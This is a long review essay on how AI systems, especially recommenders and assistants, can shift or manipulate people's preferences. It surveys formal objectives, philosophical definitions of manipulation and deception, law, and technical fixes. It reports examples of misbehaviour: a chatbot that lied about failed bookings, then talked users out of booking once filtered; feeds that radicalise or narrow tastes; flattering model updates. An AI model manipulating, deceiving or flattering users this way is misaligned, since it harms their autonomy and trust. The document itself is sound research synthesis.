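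Suppose Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. An assistant can encourage either career or leave Taylor stuck. The future cook prefers cooking and the future teacher prefers teaching, but both agree with the present Taylor that staying stuck is worst. ParetoUD therefore permits encouraging either career. It doesn't rank one above the other, because that would require comparing the scores of different selves.

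The idea generalises a test that Pettigrew proposed in 2022 for nudges, small changes that steer people's choices. Paul and Sunstein had suggested that a nudge is legitimate if people later judge that it made them better off. Pettigrew pointed out that a manipulative nudge could meet this standard by changing people's judgement, so he required that they approve of the nudge both before and after it affects them.

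Natural Bob vetoes every policy that ever shows him conspiracies, which leaves only inaction. Diana's case has the same numbers, so her trainer is never allowed to nudge her either. Because a single unwilling self can block an action, a person who could change in many ways has many potential vetoes. Even a self that only manipulation could produce can have a veto. For example, the conspiracy theorist Bob might have become could object to an assistant showing him a good guide to checking sources.

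A proposal can also pass the test and still be doubtful, because agreement among all the selves doesn't guarantee that the person will be more satisfied from day to day. In another example from the paper, a man wants to drink two units of water a day but drinks only one, because he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. An assistant can make him anxious about dehydration so that he aims for three units and drinks two. ParetoUD recommends this because every self prefers the result to inaction. But the man used to score his days at −1, and now, anxious and still missing his target, he scores them at −5. Carroll and colleagues mark this recommendation as hard to assess.

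The researchers accept that ParetoUD is often too cautious to be useful. They suggest that if no action is acceptable to every self, designers should consider whether to build the system at all. That seems sensible for Bob's recommender, but it would also rule out Diana's trainer and many teachers and therapists whose pupils and patients resist at first.

### Longer and shorter horizons

Designers might hope to avoid choosing an objective by limiting how far ahead the system plans. Carroll and colleagues found that researchers disagreed about whether this helps, and explained the disagreement by distinguishing three effects.

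A longer planning horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. If changing someone's politics takes twenty conversations, a system that plans over only ten can't learn to do it. A longer horizon can also give the system time to make up for the reward it initially loses by influencing someone, as in the click example.

The third effect works in the opposite direction, because a system with a longer horizon can account for the later drawbacks of influencing users. Clickbait gets a click now but makes users lose trust in the site's recommendations. Planning further ahead may steer a system away from clickbait that it would choose if it looked only one step ahead. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

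#### A theorem about long horizons

Carroll and colleagues prove that real-time reward creates an influence incentive under fairly weak conditions if the horizon is long enough. The theorem covers finite, deterministic DR-MDPs with two cognitive states, the original θ₀ and the influenced θ_Δ. The system can move the person to θ_Δ only by taking a particular action in a particular state, and the change is permanent.

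Let r̄(π, s, θ) be the average real-time reward per step that policy π earns in the long run, starting from world state s and cognitive state θ. Let s₀ be the initial world state, s′ the one immediately after the influence, and Π₀ the set of policies that never influence the person. If some policy π satisfies

r̄(π, s′, θ_Δ) − max_{π₀ ∈ Π₀} r̄(π₀, s₀, θ₀) > ε

for some ε > 0, then every optimal policy influences the person once H is sufficiently large. In words, if the influenced person can give a higher average score than the original person ever could, a system that plans far enough ahead will influence them.

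The proof works because any loss of reward from bringing about the change happens once, while the benefit continues at every later step. Bob's example doesn't quite fit the theorem, because he changes back if the system does nothing. If his conversion were permanent, the averages would be 100 with influence and 10 without it. Even if natural Bob scored his first exposure at −1,000,000 instead of −100, a system with a horizon of 11,113 steps would still convert him, since −1,000,000 + 100 × 11,112 is more than 10 × 11,113. However strongly Bob objects, a system that maximizes real-time reward would convert him if its horizon were long enough.

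#### Why there is no safe length

An incentive for influence can appear and disappear as the horizon changes, so the theorem does not imply that shorter horizons are always safer. In one of the paper's constructed examples, influence loses 10 points in each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, while doing nothing earns 1 point at every step. Influence is optimal only for horizons from 6 to 15 steps. A designer who tested horizons of 5 and 16 steps would find no incentive at either.

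The same change can also reduce one kind of influence and increase another. A longer horizon might stop a feed from using clickbait but let it learn how to make people addicted. Carroll and colleagues raise this possibility but say it remains unclear whether real recommenders find such strategies.

It can be hard to tell what a system's horizon is. Suppose a site chooses each video by predicting how long the user's whole session will last if they watch it next. The site plans only one video at a time, but it records how long sessions actually last, retrains its predictor on them and chooses again. The researchers argue that repeating this cycle amounts to a standard method of reinforcement learning, so the system should converge on the best long-term policy if its predictions are accurate enough. In practice, predictions are noisy and users change, which may weaken the effect.

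### What the model leaves out

Carroll and colleagues assume that the system knows every reward function and how the person moves between cognitive states. They argue that this strengthens their conclusion, because choosing between objectives is difficult even with full knowledge. They are right about the philosophical problem, but the assumption matters a great deal for using the objectives in practice. ParetoUD, for example, requires knowing the opinions of the people Bob might become. The researchers suggest learning these from other people already in those states, but this works only if people in the same state evaluate things alike and change in the same ways.

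The model also needs a well-defined policy of doing nothing. In the clickbait example, the researchers treat showing ordinary news as inaction, a choice they admit is somewhat arbitrary. If they had treated clickbait as the default, showing news would have counted as influence, because it would have kept people from becoming disillusioned.

Including beliefs in the cognitive state creates another difficulty. If a doctor's assistant tells Alice that her soup is full of salt and she changes her order, then under the model, this may count as a change of reward function and therefore as influence. Carroll and colleagues agree that counting learning a fact as influence seems strange. Their definition allows it because existing methods for learning rewards don't reliably separate what people want from what they believe. As a result, constrained real-time reward could forbid an assistant from telling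 Alice something true that she wouldn't otherwise have learned.

The model also cannot directly represent a person's preferences about how their preferences change. For example, it can represent Natural Bob's dislike of seeing conspiracies, but not his willingness to change his mind after a fair debate.

The examples are tiny, and the researchers chose the numbers by hand. This is enough for their main purpose, because one counterexample shows that an objective can fail. But the examples don't show how often the objectives would fail with real people, or which would do the least harm. The researchers also decided for themselves which recommendations are bad, and they invite readers to disagree.

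They don't conclude that the problem is hopeless. People help friends who change their minds without a theory of whose preferences count, and societies hold elections even though no voting rule satisfies every reasonable condition. An assistant might likewise make compromises that most people find acceptable. But someone still has to say what makes a compromise acceptable, and they couldn't distinguish Bob from Diana by scores alone.

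### Norms instead of preferences

One response is to stop aligning AI systems with preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) criticises what it calls the preferentist approach. This approach assumes that people roughly maximise the satisfaction of their preferences, that rational agents maximise expected utility, and that an aligned system should satisfy the preferences of one person or the combined preferences of many.

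They object that a ranking of outcomes leaves out much of what people mean by their values. People form preferences from reasons, using ideas such as kindness or honesty, and they may have no common scale for comparing different values. Expected utility theory describes how an agent can pursue its preferences consistently, but not which preferences are acceptable. Someone who believes every conspiracy theory could still meet its requirements. And because preferences change and depend on context, a general-purpose assistant can't use them to decide what to do when they conflict.

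Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should follow norms suited to their social roles, and that the people affected should negotiate and agree on those norms. A general-purpose assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant, and a system with a narrower job should meet the standards of that job.

This could distinguish Bob's case from Diana's, because people who use a personal trainer expect some unwelcome encouragement, while nobody expects a news feed to turn them into a conspiracy theorist. The payoffs alone don't include this information about the system's role. Considering the role would also give designers a reason to reject the feed's behaviour without first deciding which of Bob's selves is the real one.

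Roles are less useful in Alice's case. A good assistant should respect her decisions and also help her keep the promises she makes to herself, so people who agree on the role may still disagree about the burger. They could settle this with a more specific rule, such as letting users decide in advance when a later request may cancel an earlier one. But a general assistant does so many different things that it may need many such rules. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe their paper as a broad review and research agenda rather than a decisive argument for any one position.

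Kanwal and Tran keep the focus on preferences but propose that a system should govern how they develop over time, an approach they call constructive alignment. They want a person's values to remain coherent, grounded in good information, endorsed by the person on reflection, and protected from manipulation. They also want those values to leave the person able to act in an uncertain future.

They also reject the idea that shaping preferences is always an intrusion. Schools try to teach fairness and tolerance, and public health campaigns try to make people want to stop smoking. An assistant governed this way could nudge Diana without the consent of every possible future version of her. But it would need a standard for which value changes are legitimate. Reflective endorsement doesn't fully provide one, because someone would still have to decide which version of Alice to ask.

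Social norms change too, which is the subject of a 2026 paper by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero. Carroll and colleagues suggest that their model could represent a society by treating its combined preferences as the changing reward function. The same choices about which preferences count would then arise for a whole society. A system that followed the norms of its launch date could hold back moral progress, much as initial reward does for one person. If it followed current norms instead, and millions of people used it every day, it could help change those norms.

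## What separates manipulation from counsel

Designers who want an assistant to play its role well, or to guide how someone's preferences develop, need to know which ways of changing a person's mind are acceptable. Suppose Alice is about to give up her diet, and either of two assistants could persuade her to continue, so that she ends up preferring soup. The first explains what her latest blood test means, admits that one burger a week would do little harm, and answers her questions until she decides. The second tells her every evening that her friends will think she is weak, and responds coldly whenever she mentions food she likes.

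Compared with the no-action baseline, both assistants would produce the same shift in Alice's preferences and the same benefit to her health. Most people would still say that the first assistant advised Alice and the second manipulated her, so the difference must lie in how each one changed her mind.

### Philosophical accounts of manipulation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, substantially revised by Robert Noggle in March 2026) reviews how philosophers have tried to define manipulation between people. One influential definition, from Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, is influence that a person isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. For example, a surgeon who wants a patient to agree to an operation might mention its 90 percent survival rate but not its 10 percent death rate, and few patients would notice the effect.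 But guilt trips, peer pressure and nagging can also be manipulative, and people usually notice them. Alice's second assistant doesn't hide what it is doing either. Some philosophers reply that manipulators hide their intentions rather than their influence, but a teenager who nags a parent for a new phone hides neither.

Other philosophers say that manipulation bypasses reason. If this means that the person doesn't deliberate at all, the definition covers little besides hypnosis. It leaves out Alice's case, since she still thinks about what to eat while her assistant shames her. The definition is too broad if it counts any influence that isn't rational, because it then includes things that don't seem manipulative. For example, graphic pictures of diseased lungs can put people off smoking without telling them anything new, and a candidate who dresses up for an interview gives the employer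 almost no evidence about an ordinary working day.

Massimo Renzo argues that manipulators exploit people's ability to respond to reasons rather than bypass it. An assistant that falsely claimed to have recovered from Alice's illness would exploit her sensible inference that former patients know what works. On Renzo's account, manipulation makes people fail to do what they have reason to do, or do it for the wrong reason. It is hard to say which reasons are wrong. If Alice keeps to her diet partly to please a friend, that could be a wrong reason or just one of the ordinary reasons people have for eating well.

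A third approach treats manipulation as trickery. The manipulator gets someone to adopt a faulty mental state, such as a false belief, undeserved guilt or excessive attention to something unimportant. Iago manipulates Othello this way. The paper *Interpersonal Manipulation* accepts that this approach avoids the counterexamples to hidden influence and bypassed reason, but rejects it anyway. Nagging is a problem for this approach too, because a nagged parent may have no false beliefs or inappropriate feelings. Supporters also disagree about whether the mental state must be faulty or whether the manipulator only has to think it is. Under the second version, honest mistakes don't count as manipulation, but that version is hard to apply to a chatbot unless we can say what the chatbot thinks.

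Most philosophers who discuss manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion say only that some manipulation works this way. Such pressure easily explains nagging. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe similar pressure on a patient who takes a drug only because the doctor would be upset otherwise. But pressure can't explain all manipulation, because Iago manipulates Othello without it.

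In 2025 Noggle tried to cover both trickery and pressure by defining manipulation as influence that works by causing a mistake. Trickery causes a faulty mental state, while pressure causes people to act against their better judgement. Alice makes the second kind of mistake if she thinks her friends' opinions shouldn't matter but gives in anyway. This seems less true of a parent who buys the phone because a quiet evening is worth the price.

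Michael Klenk argues that people manipulate when they try to influence someone without caring whether their method reveals reasons to that person. Alice's first assistant passes this test, but her second fails it. The account also applies to a feed that promotes whatever gets clicks. However, the well-dressed candidate is a counterexample here too, since most candidates wear a suit because suits work, without considering whether it gives the employer a reason to hire them.

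Perhaps no definition fits every case. Shlomo Cohen argues that "manipulation" is a cluster concept, covering acts that resemble clear examples to varying degrees, with no sharp boundary. Byrnes concludes more pessimistically that, for AI, no robust definition of manipulation exists. As a practical response, Anne Barnhill suggests identifying the feature of an influence that people object to and asking whether that feature is a problem.

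### Incentive and intent

Most of these accounts were written with human manipulators in mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an algorithm that tries out notifications and layouts and keeps whichever increase engagement. It may end up with a design that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen it. We could say that manipulation requires no intention, that the algorithm manipulates only in a looser sense, or that its designers were careless.

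In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) take an approach closer to Barnhill's. They identify four features that definitions of manipulation draw on (incentive, intent, covertness and harm) and ask how to measure each in a system without assuming that it has a mind.

Causal influence diagrams can show where training may give a system an incentive to influence people, but it isn't obvious how to draw one for a chatbot. The person drawing it has to decide whether a user's beliefs, preferences and moods are separate variables, and the model's internal representations may not separate them the same way. Someone inspecting the model may therefore not recognize a plan that would change the user's mind.

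A language model can also learn manipulative behaviour without being rewarded for it, by imitating the novels and web pages in its training data. And a system with an incentive to manipulate may never act on it. Carroll and colleagues therefore think incentives are more useful for preventing manipulation than for defining it.

Under one definition, a system has intent if we can understand it as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective. If manipulation didn't require intent, a feed that showed something harmful while trying out items at random could count as manipulative. Hal Ashton proposes that a system intends a result if it has alternatives, can detect the result, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from it. Foresight is the hardest of these conditions to check, because researchers can't simply read a language model's expectations from its internal workings.

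#### A causal test of intention

*The Reasons that Agents Act*, by Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues, defines intention by what would make an agent willing to act differently. An agent intends to cause outcome o with action a if some other action a′ would be just as good for the agent were it guaranteed to cause o too. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys a neighbour's car. Bob intended to get the money, because he would have had no reason to start the fire if he could have got the money without it. He did not intend to destroy the car, because he would still have wanted the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

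The same test can identify how an assistant brings about the outcome it is rewarded for. Suppose an assistant earns 5 points if Alice orders soup and none otherwise. It sends her an alarming message, and she becomes frightened, orders soup, and sleeps badly. Its alternative was to say nothing, which would have earned no points.

- If silence were guaranteed to lead to a soup order, it would earn the same 5 points, so the assistant intended the order.
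- If silence were guaranteed to frighten her just as much, and her fear is what makes her order soup, silence would again earn 5 points. The assistant therefore intended to frighten her.
- If silence were guaranteed to make her sleep badly, it would still earn nothing, so her bad night was a side effect.

An assistant that explained her blood test would also intend the order, but it would intend to get it through her understanding of the result instead of her fear. The test for intended means can be used to identify which of these the system relied on, but not to decide which is acceptable.

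This matters because good and bad systems can intend the same result. In another example from the paper, a recommender earns a point if the user watches what it shows. The user watches anything that matches their taste and anything addictive, so a recommender that always matches their taste and one that always shows addictive videos both earn the point, and both intend the user to watch. To tell them apart, researchers could imagine a user who isn't tempted by addictive videos. If a recommender would stop showing those videos to that user, it was relying on temptation.

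Most actions have more than one purpose. A donor may want to help people, impress friends and get a tax deduction, and may be willing to donate for any two of these benefits but not for only one. In that case no single outcome passes the simple test, so the full definition uses the smallest set of outcomes that together would make another action just as good.

Ward and colleagues prove that a causal diagram permits an intention under the same path condition as an instrumental control incentive. They also give a version of their test for intention that uses only behaviour, but it matches the original only if the agent adapts optimally when circumstances change. If a chatbot learned in training to alarm people, it might continue after the rewards for doing so stopped, and the behavioural test could then miss why it learned to alarm them.

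#### Deception

Deception is narrower than manipulation. Carroll and colleagues describe broad agreement that a deceiver intends to make someone believe something the deceiver thinks is false. *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (Ward et al., 2023) turns this into a causal definition, in which one agent deceives another if it intentionally causes the other to hold a false belief that the first agent does not hold. An agent believes a claim if it acts as though it had observed that the claim is true, so the definition doesn't depend on conscious thought.

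True statements can also deceive. Someone who doesn't want a friend to board a plane might describe several real crashes, hoping the friend will conclude that this flight is dangerous. Nagging again falls outside the definition, because it doesn't have to create a false belief.

### Covertness and harm

Carroll and colleagues define covertness as the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Researchers could ask people whether a system influenced them, but people may be mistaken, and the question can prompt them to say yes. Researchers could instead test how well people predict what the system will do, on the theory that it is harder to secretly influence people who understand how the system works. Most people would then count as at least partly unaware, since even the designers of a large model don't fully understand it. It is also unclear what people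 have to know for influence not to be covert. Alice might know that she is talking to an AI system but not how it chooses its answers or how its developers trained it.

Carroll and colleagues think that manipulation probably has to be covert. They call an influence persuasion if people know about it and accept it, and coercion if people know about it but don't accept it. Coercion seems like the wrong label for Alice's second assistant. The paper cites a definition of coercion as leaving someone only one acceptable option, and Alice can still order a burger and put up with the sulking.

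Under one definition, an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. This requires a baseline for comparison, which is hard to choose, as it is for preference shifts. Even with an agreed baseline, people would disagree about whether a change was for the worse, particularly if it moved someone's politics to the left or right. Some researchers avoid this judgement by counting all intentional influence as manipulation. But that would class a tutoring program as manipulative for arranging maths exercises so that pupils learn more, which is its purpose.

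Platforms could instead ask users, as Carroll and colleagues suggest, how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month and, after a change, whether they approve of it. This would give users some say over what counts as harm, although the company has an obvious conflict of interest if users want to spend less time there.

Manipulation can also help someone. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a woman has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to return, and a friend manipulates her into staying away. The friend may well have done the right thing, but helping her honestly would have been better, which suggests that manipulation is objectionable for some reason besides harm. A definition based only on bad results would leave out that reason, and would also excuse Alice's second assistant if her health improved enough.

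### Legitimate changes of values

Nora Ammann's *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, a 2023 series of online essays, considers what makes a change of values good as well as what makes influence bad. The essays argue that human values are malleable, that some changes to them are legitimate and others aren't, and that AI systems are increasingly able to affect which changes occur.

Ammann uses "legitimate" much as political philosophers do when they ask whether a government came to power in the right way, whatever its policies. In the main example, three people come to love jazz. Daniel suspects that he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening carefully and going to concerts until he appreciates the music. Elsa joins a cult that uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love jazz. Finley has no opinion about jazz, but a recommender keeps showing videos about it,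 and a few weeks later Finley is obsessed.

Since all three end up with the same harmless taste, any difference must come from the process. Ammann proposes that a process is more legitimate the more the person directs it and the more they can slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel could have stopped going to concerts at any time, while the cult worked to take that freedom away from Elsa. Finley is in between. Nobody forced them to watch the videos, but they didn't go looking for jazz, and the recommender may have made it harder to stop watching.

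This standard avoids the problem that made several of the objectives in the previous section fail, because nobody has to decide whether the earlier or later self is the better judge of jazz. But directing a change and being able to reverse it can conflict. When Alice asked her assistant to refuse her later requests for unhealthy food, she was directing her own future by giving up some of her ability to change course. Ammann accepts that the standard would sometimes rule out good changes, such as making everyone in the world peaceful at the press of a button.

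#### Causing bad changes and blocking good ones

An AI system could change people's preferences illegitimately without anyone intending it. Ammann draws on research into performative power, a measure of how much a company can change a population through its algorithm. A company with little of this power can only predict what people will want, but a company with a lot can also steer them, much as Russell warned about feeds. An assistant might become more accurate at guessing what someone wants for dinner by narrowing their tastes until they always ask for a burger and fries.

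The opposite risk is that a system prevents people from changing when they should be free to. Ammann gives several reasons to think this is a real harm. A society that stopped its members from taking up new pursuits would deny them an important freedom. And as John Stuart Mill argued, people have often been wrong about what is right or valuable, so they should protect their ability to change their minds.

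People can lose that ability through what the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls value collapse. Once people measure something they care about, they pay more attention to what the measure includes and less to everything else. A student who starts out curious may come to care mainly about grades. Ammann expects AI systems to intensify this. A person reading job applications may see an unusual candidate and realise that the company has been looking for the wrong qualities. A system that ranks applications by the company's existing criteria will tend to filter that candidate out, and nobody will learn that the criteria are wrong.

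Reward lock-in would do something similar to an individual. An assistant that kept serving the tastes Alice had in January might never manipulate her in any ordinary sense, but could still keep her from finding out that she likes something else. The definitions of manipulation don't cover this, since they concern changes someone causes.

### Education, therapy and advertising

Education is a difficult test for Ammann's standard, because children don't choose most of what they learn and often can't stop. It also tests the hidden-influence account, since a six-year-old has little idea how a teacher is shaping their character. Yet few people consider teaching manipulation. One explanation is that good teaching eventually gives pupils the ability to question what they were taught, so they gain more control over their values than they lose. But this makes the legitimacy of teaching depend on results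 that nobody can check until years later. Ammann treats education and parenting as cases that still need study.

Therapy fits better, provided that patients choose it and can leave. Many want it to change feelings and habits that argument alone can't, so their consent can cover influence that isn't rational. The therapist's aims matter too. Sharma and colleagues cite the psychotherapist Carl Rogers, who tried to restore people's ability to recognise their own values and act on them. They warn that an assistant that substitutes its own judgement for people's own risks disempowering them, even if it is trying to help.

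Philosophers disagree about whether advertising is manipulative. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith thought it manufactured desires, while Robert Arrington argued that it very seldom manipulates anyone. Advertising that gives accurate information about a product is the least suspect. Marlboro's cigarette advertisements featuring a cowboy gave smokers no information about the product, but linked it with health and vigour. The company's aim of selling cigarettes wasn't hidden, but viewers may not have noticed how the association affected them.

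A company is responsible for deliberately putting something at the top of a feed because it exploits a weakness, even though something has to go there. Platforms might object that every layout influences people, so they can't be blamed for choosing a profitable one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar defence of nudges with the example of a crowded subway car. Passengers can't avoid bumping into each other, but that doesn't entitle one of them to shove a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes.

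### Manipulation in law and company policy

Lawmakers need a definition that courts can apply. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) examines the European Parliament's draft of June 2023. The draft banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the technique impaired someone's ability to make an informed decision, led them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and caused or was likely to cause significant harm.

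The paper's main objection is that the draft protected behaviour but not preferences. A system could change what someone wants now and affect what they do only much later, when it would be hard to connect the two. Franklin and colleagues also wanted "subliminal" to cover more than images shown too briefly to notice. Their preferred definition includes cases where people don't know that something is trying to influence them, how the influence works, or how it affects their decisions and values.

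Under one proposal, a decision is informed only if the person understands it, has accurate information, knows how AI influenced them and is free from manipulation. The last condition looks circular in a law that identifies manipulation partly by whether it impairs informed decisions. The other conditions would be easier for a court to apply, because it could check what a system told someone and whether it was true.

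The EU's 2024 Act kept the same basic structure in Article 5, and the ban has applied since February 2025. The ban still refers to distorting behaviour rather than preferences, but it no longer lists personality traits among the vulnerabilities that a system must not exploit. It covers techniques that have either the objective or the effect of distorting behaviour. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is transparent and respects people's autonomy. According to the guidelines, a system may also learn manipulative techniques that its provider never intended, for instance by exploiting human feedback.

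Under these rules, Alice's second assistant might be manipulative but legal. It pressures her into a decision she would not otherwise have made, but a court might not find significant harm if the result is a better diet and a few unpleasant evenings.

AI companies set an even higher bar for harm in the policies that govern their most capable models. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks that its Preparedness Framework tracks and said it would address persuasion in other ways, such as restricting political campaigning and investigating misuse. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework that September. Its threshold concerns models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, where severe harm would be likely to result.

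DeepMind's threshold is therefore based on what a model can do to people, and applying it doesn't require knowing what the model intends. That makes it easier to test, but an assistant that gradually narrowed millions of people's tastes might never reach it. Neither company's policy targets the kind of flattery that OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o produced.

### Clear cases and disputed ones

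The accounts agree most about the extremes. Under all of them, it is acceptable for an assistant to honestly answer Alice's questions about her blood test. Nearly everyone would object to an assistant that invented a bad result to sell her supplements, even philosophers who think manipulation is often harmless, because it would be lying to her for profit. The table applies four of the definitions to cases like these, though some of the answers are debatable.

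| What the assistant does | Hidden influence | Trickery | Pressure | Carelessness about reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains a real test result and answers questions | No | No | No | No |
| Invents a test result | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Openly nags Alice to order soup | No | No | Yes | Probably |
| Quietly lists soup first | Yes | Probably not | No | Probably |
| Argues honestly for a side that a coin toss chose | Partly | Probably not | No | Unclear |

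The last row describes the agent that Herdağdelen and colleagues gave to professional analysts. Its arguments were honest and the analysts could examine them, but the analysts didn't know why the agent favoured one answer. People who think good reasons are enough will see nothing wrong with this, while those who think people should also know what is steering them will object, even if every argument was sound.

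A developer could forbid invented test results without settling what separates manipulation from counsel. But a system that still earns reward for influencing people may move to behaviour that the rule doesn't cover. When Williams and colleagues filtered out conversations in which their chatbot lied about failed bookings, it learned to talk users out of booking instead. Talking someone out of a purchase can be good advice, so a filter would need to distinguish those cases from manipulation.

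## Technical ways to remove the incentive

Designers can change the reward so that influencing the user no longer raises it. They then don't have to judge whether each reply or recommendation is manipulative and filter out the ones that are. Most such proposals come from research on recommender systems, where the user's response is usually a click, which is easier to model than a conversation.

### Penalising shifts in preferences

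In 2022, Carroll and colleagues proposed that companies estimate how a new recommender would change its users before releasing it, and train it to avoid suspicious changes.

A platform can't observe preferences directly, only the lists it showed people and the items they chose. The method therefore assumes a choice model, a rule that gives the probability that someone with certain preferences will pick each item from a list. The researchers train a neural network to estimate a user's preferences from their history. The choice model turns each estimate into a predicted choice, and the network is adjusted until these predictions match what people chose. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the researchers let it produce a list, simulate the user's choice, add both to the history and repeat.

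They also need a standard for judging the forecast. They name a few "safe shifts" that they are willing to trust and treat large departures from these as suspicious, so they don't have to define bad changes. One safe shift is no change. Another is the "natural" shift, ideally the way someone's preferences would develop if they could consider everything on offer. Nobody has data on such a person, so the researchers substitute a user who receives random recommendations.

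The recommender then maximises the expected sum, over all steps, of

r̂_t(u_t) + ν₁ r̂_t(u_0) + ν₂ r̂_t(u_t^rnd).

Here r̂_t(u) is how much a person with preferences u would value the item that the user chose at step t. The user's actual preferences are u_t, their initial preferences are u_0, and the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations are u_t^rnd. The weights ν₁ and ν₂ set the strength of the penalty. A recommender that gives people a new taste and then satisfies it scores well on the first term but usually badly on the others.

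In the earlier click example, a provocative feed got 7 clicks over ten recommendations and a neutral feed got 5. With the user's initial taste, the provocative feed would have got 3 and the neutral feed 5. With ν₂ = 0, the totals are 7 + 3ν₁ and 5 + 5ν₁, so the neutral feed scores higher if ν₁ is greater than 1. Over longer periods, ν₁ has to be larger, up to 1.5.

The random baseline gives much less protection here. If half of all random recommendations are provocative, about 99 percent of users will see at least two of them within ten recommendations and acquire the taste anyway, so the penalty would treat the taste as natural.

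#### The simulated test

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users whose preferences were directions on a circle. All users started near 130 degrees. Users near 80 or 270 degrees chose more predictably, so a recommender could gain engagement by moving users there. The table gives average totals for recommenders trained directly on these users. Those trained with a penalty gave all three terms equal weight.

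| Recommender | Engagement | Judged by initial preferences | Judged by "natural" preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |

Without a penalty, the long-term recommender drove users to one part of the circle, and its recommendations were worthless by their original standards. The short-sighted one did the same to a lesser degree. The penalty kept users much closer to both baselines, but it reduced the long-term recommender's engagement by 30 percent. The researchers describe the loss of engagement as slight, though few companies would willingly accept one that large.

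The penalised recommenders were trained on all three scores, so their improvement is unsurprising. A harder test was to train the long-term recommender only on the network's simulated users and then evaluate it on the "real" ones. It still scored 5.48, 5.61 and 4.43. The network underestimated how far an unpenalised recommender would move people, but it ranked the recommenders correctly.

The experiment can't show that the method would work on real people, because the researchers deliberately built a setting that rewarded manipulation. Real preferences also change through beliefs about the world, and modeling this might take far more data. The model of how users make choices may also be wrong. No list of safe shifts is complete, so the penalty will also discourage some harmless or welcome changes.

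### Removing the path through preferences

A penalty for moving people away from a baseline gives a recommender an incentive to keep them near it. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) instead aims for a system that gains nothing from either changing people or keeping them the same.

They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what condition it should be in and easy to do harm by deliberately changing it. Someone's political beliefs are an example. The path-specific objective leaves out the causal path from the system's action through those beliefs to the reward. The system chooses the action a that maximises the expected value of

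U(π, a, Z_ā),

where U is the total reward, π is the policy the system expects to follow afterwards, and Z_ā is how the delicate part of the world would have developed after a default action ā. The designers thus score an action as though it had its usual effects on everything except the user's preferences.

If the default in the click example is a neutral feed, the provocative feed scores only 3, compared with 5 for the neutral feed, because the calculation leaves the user's taste unchanged. With a random default, the calculation would again include the new taste.

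The paper's example is an agent hurrying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but someone is standing in it, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and takes the short way. If the person's position is treated as delicate, the agent takes the long way, because it calculates its reward as if pushing wouldn't move the person. It still takes the short way if the person falls into the river by accident. Similarly, a feed would respond to a taste that its user had picked up from friends, or to one that the feed had created by accident while trying out items at random.

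#### Drift without an incentive

Farquhar and colleagues tested the objective on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site, where selection among many recommenders had made users' interests drift faster. They treated users' interests as delicate but not their loyalty to the site, since there is nothing wrong with earning loyalty through good service. They changed the score used to select recommenders so that it no longer counted the effect of changed interests.

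The researchers tried three baselines: users' interests held fixed, a simple rule for how interests grow, and the interests users would have developed under random recommendations. All three slowed the drift by similar amounts without meaningfully reducing accuracy, but loyalty changed as much as before. Training time increased by less than 15 percent.

But users' interests still drifted a good deal, because a recommender can influence them without having an incentive to. Even a recommender that chose entirely at random and learned nothing caused some drift, since the simulation makes users more interested in whatever they see. An accurate recommender causes more because it keeps showing people the same topics.

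Farquhar and colleagues say that their method is safe only if the delicate part of the world is also stable, meaning that actions not intended to change it are unlikely to do harm. In their example, this condition fails when the articles a person finds most interesting also radicalise them, because a feed designed only to be interesting will then radicalise them. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because people already face pressure from many directions. The experiment on X's feed gives mixed support for this, since it detected changes in policy views but not in party loyalties.

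The calculation also requires designers to draw the causal graph, observe at least part of what users believe or want, and decide which parts of a person are delicate. Beyond a single step, experiments can't measure the quantity in the formula without further assumptions, so designers would have to compute it in a simulation. The accuracy of the result would then depend on the simulated users, as with the penalty.

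### Keeping preferences stationary

If harmless-looking recommendations can shift people's preferences, designers could aim to keep those preferences stable. In *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, Dean and Morgenstern (2022) work out mathematically what that would require.

They represent a person's preferences as an arrow p of length 1 and each item as another arrow q of length 1. The person's rating of the item is p · q, which is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. After each recommendation, the preferences become

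p_{t+1} ∝ p_t + η_t (p_t · q_t) q_t,

rescaled to length 1. People move towards items they like and away from items they dislike, and η_t is how sensitive they are.

In this model, a platform can easily get high ratings by finding one item that the user likes at all and showing it forever, because the user's preferences will turn towards it. The platform needs to learn very little about its users, since it can change their preferences to fit the items it has. People who began with slightly different tastes end up with the same one if they receive the same item, which Dean and Morgenstern call mode collapse.

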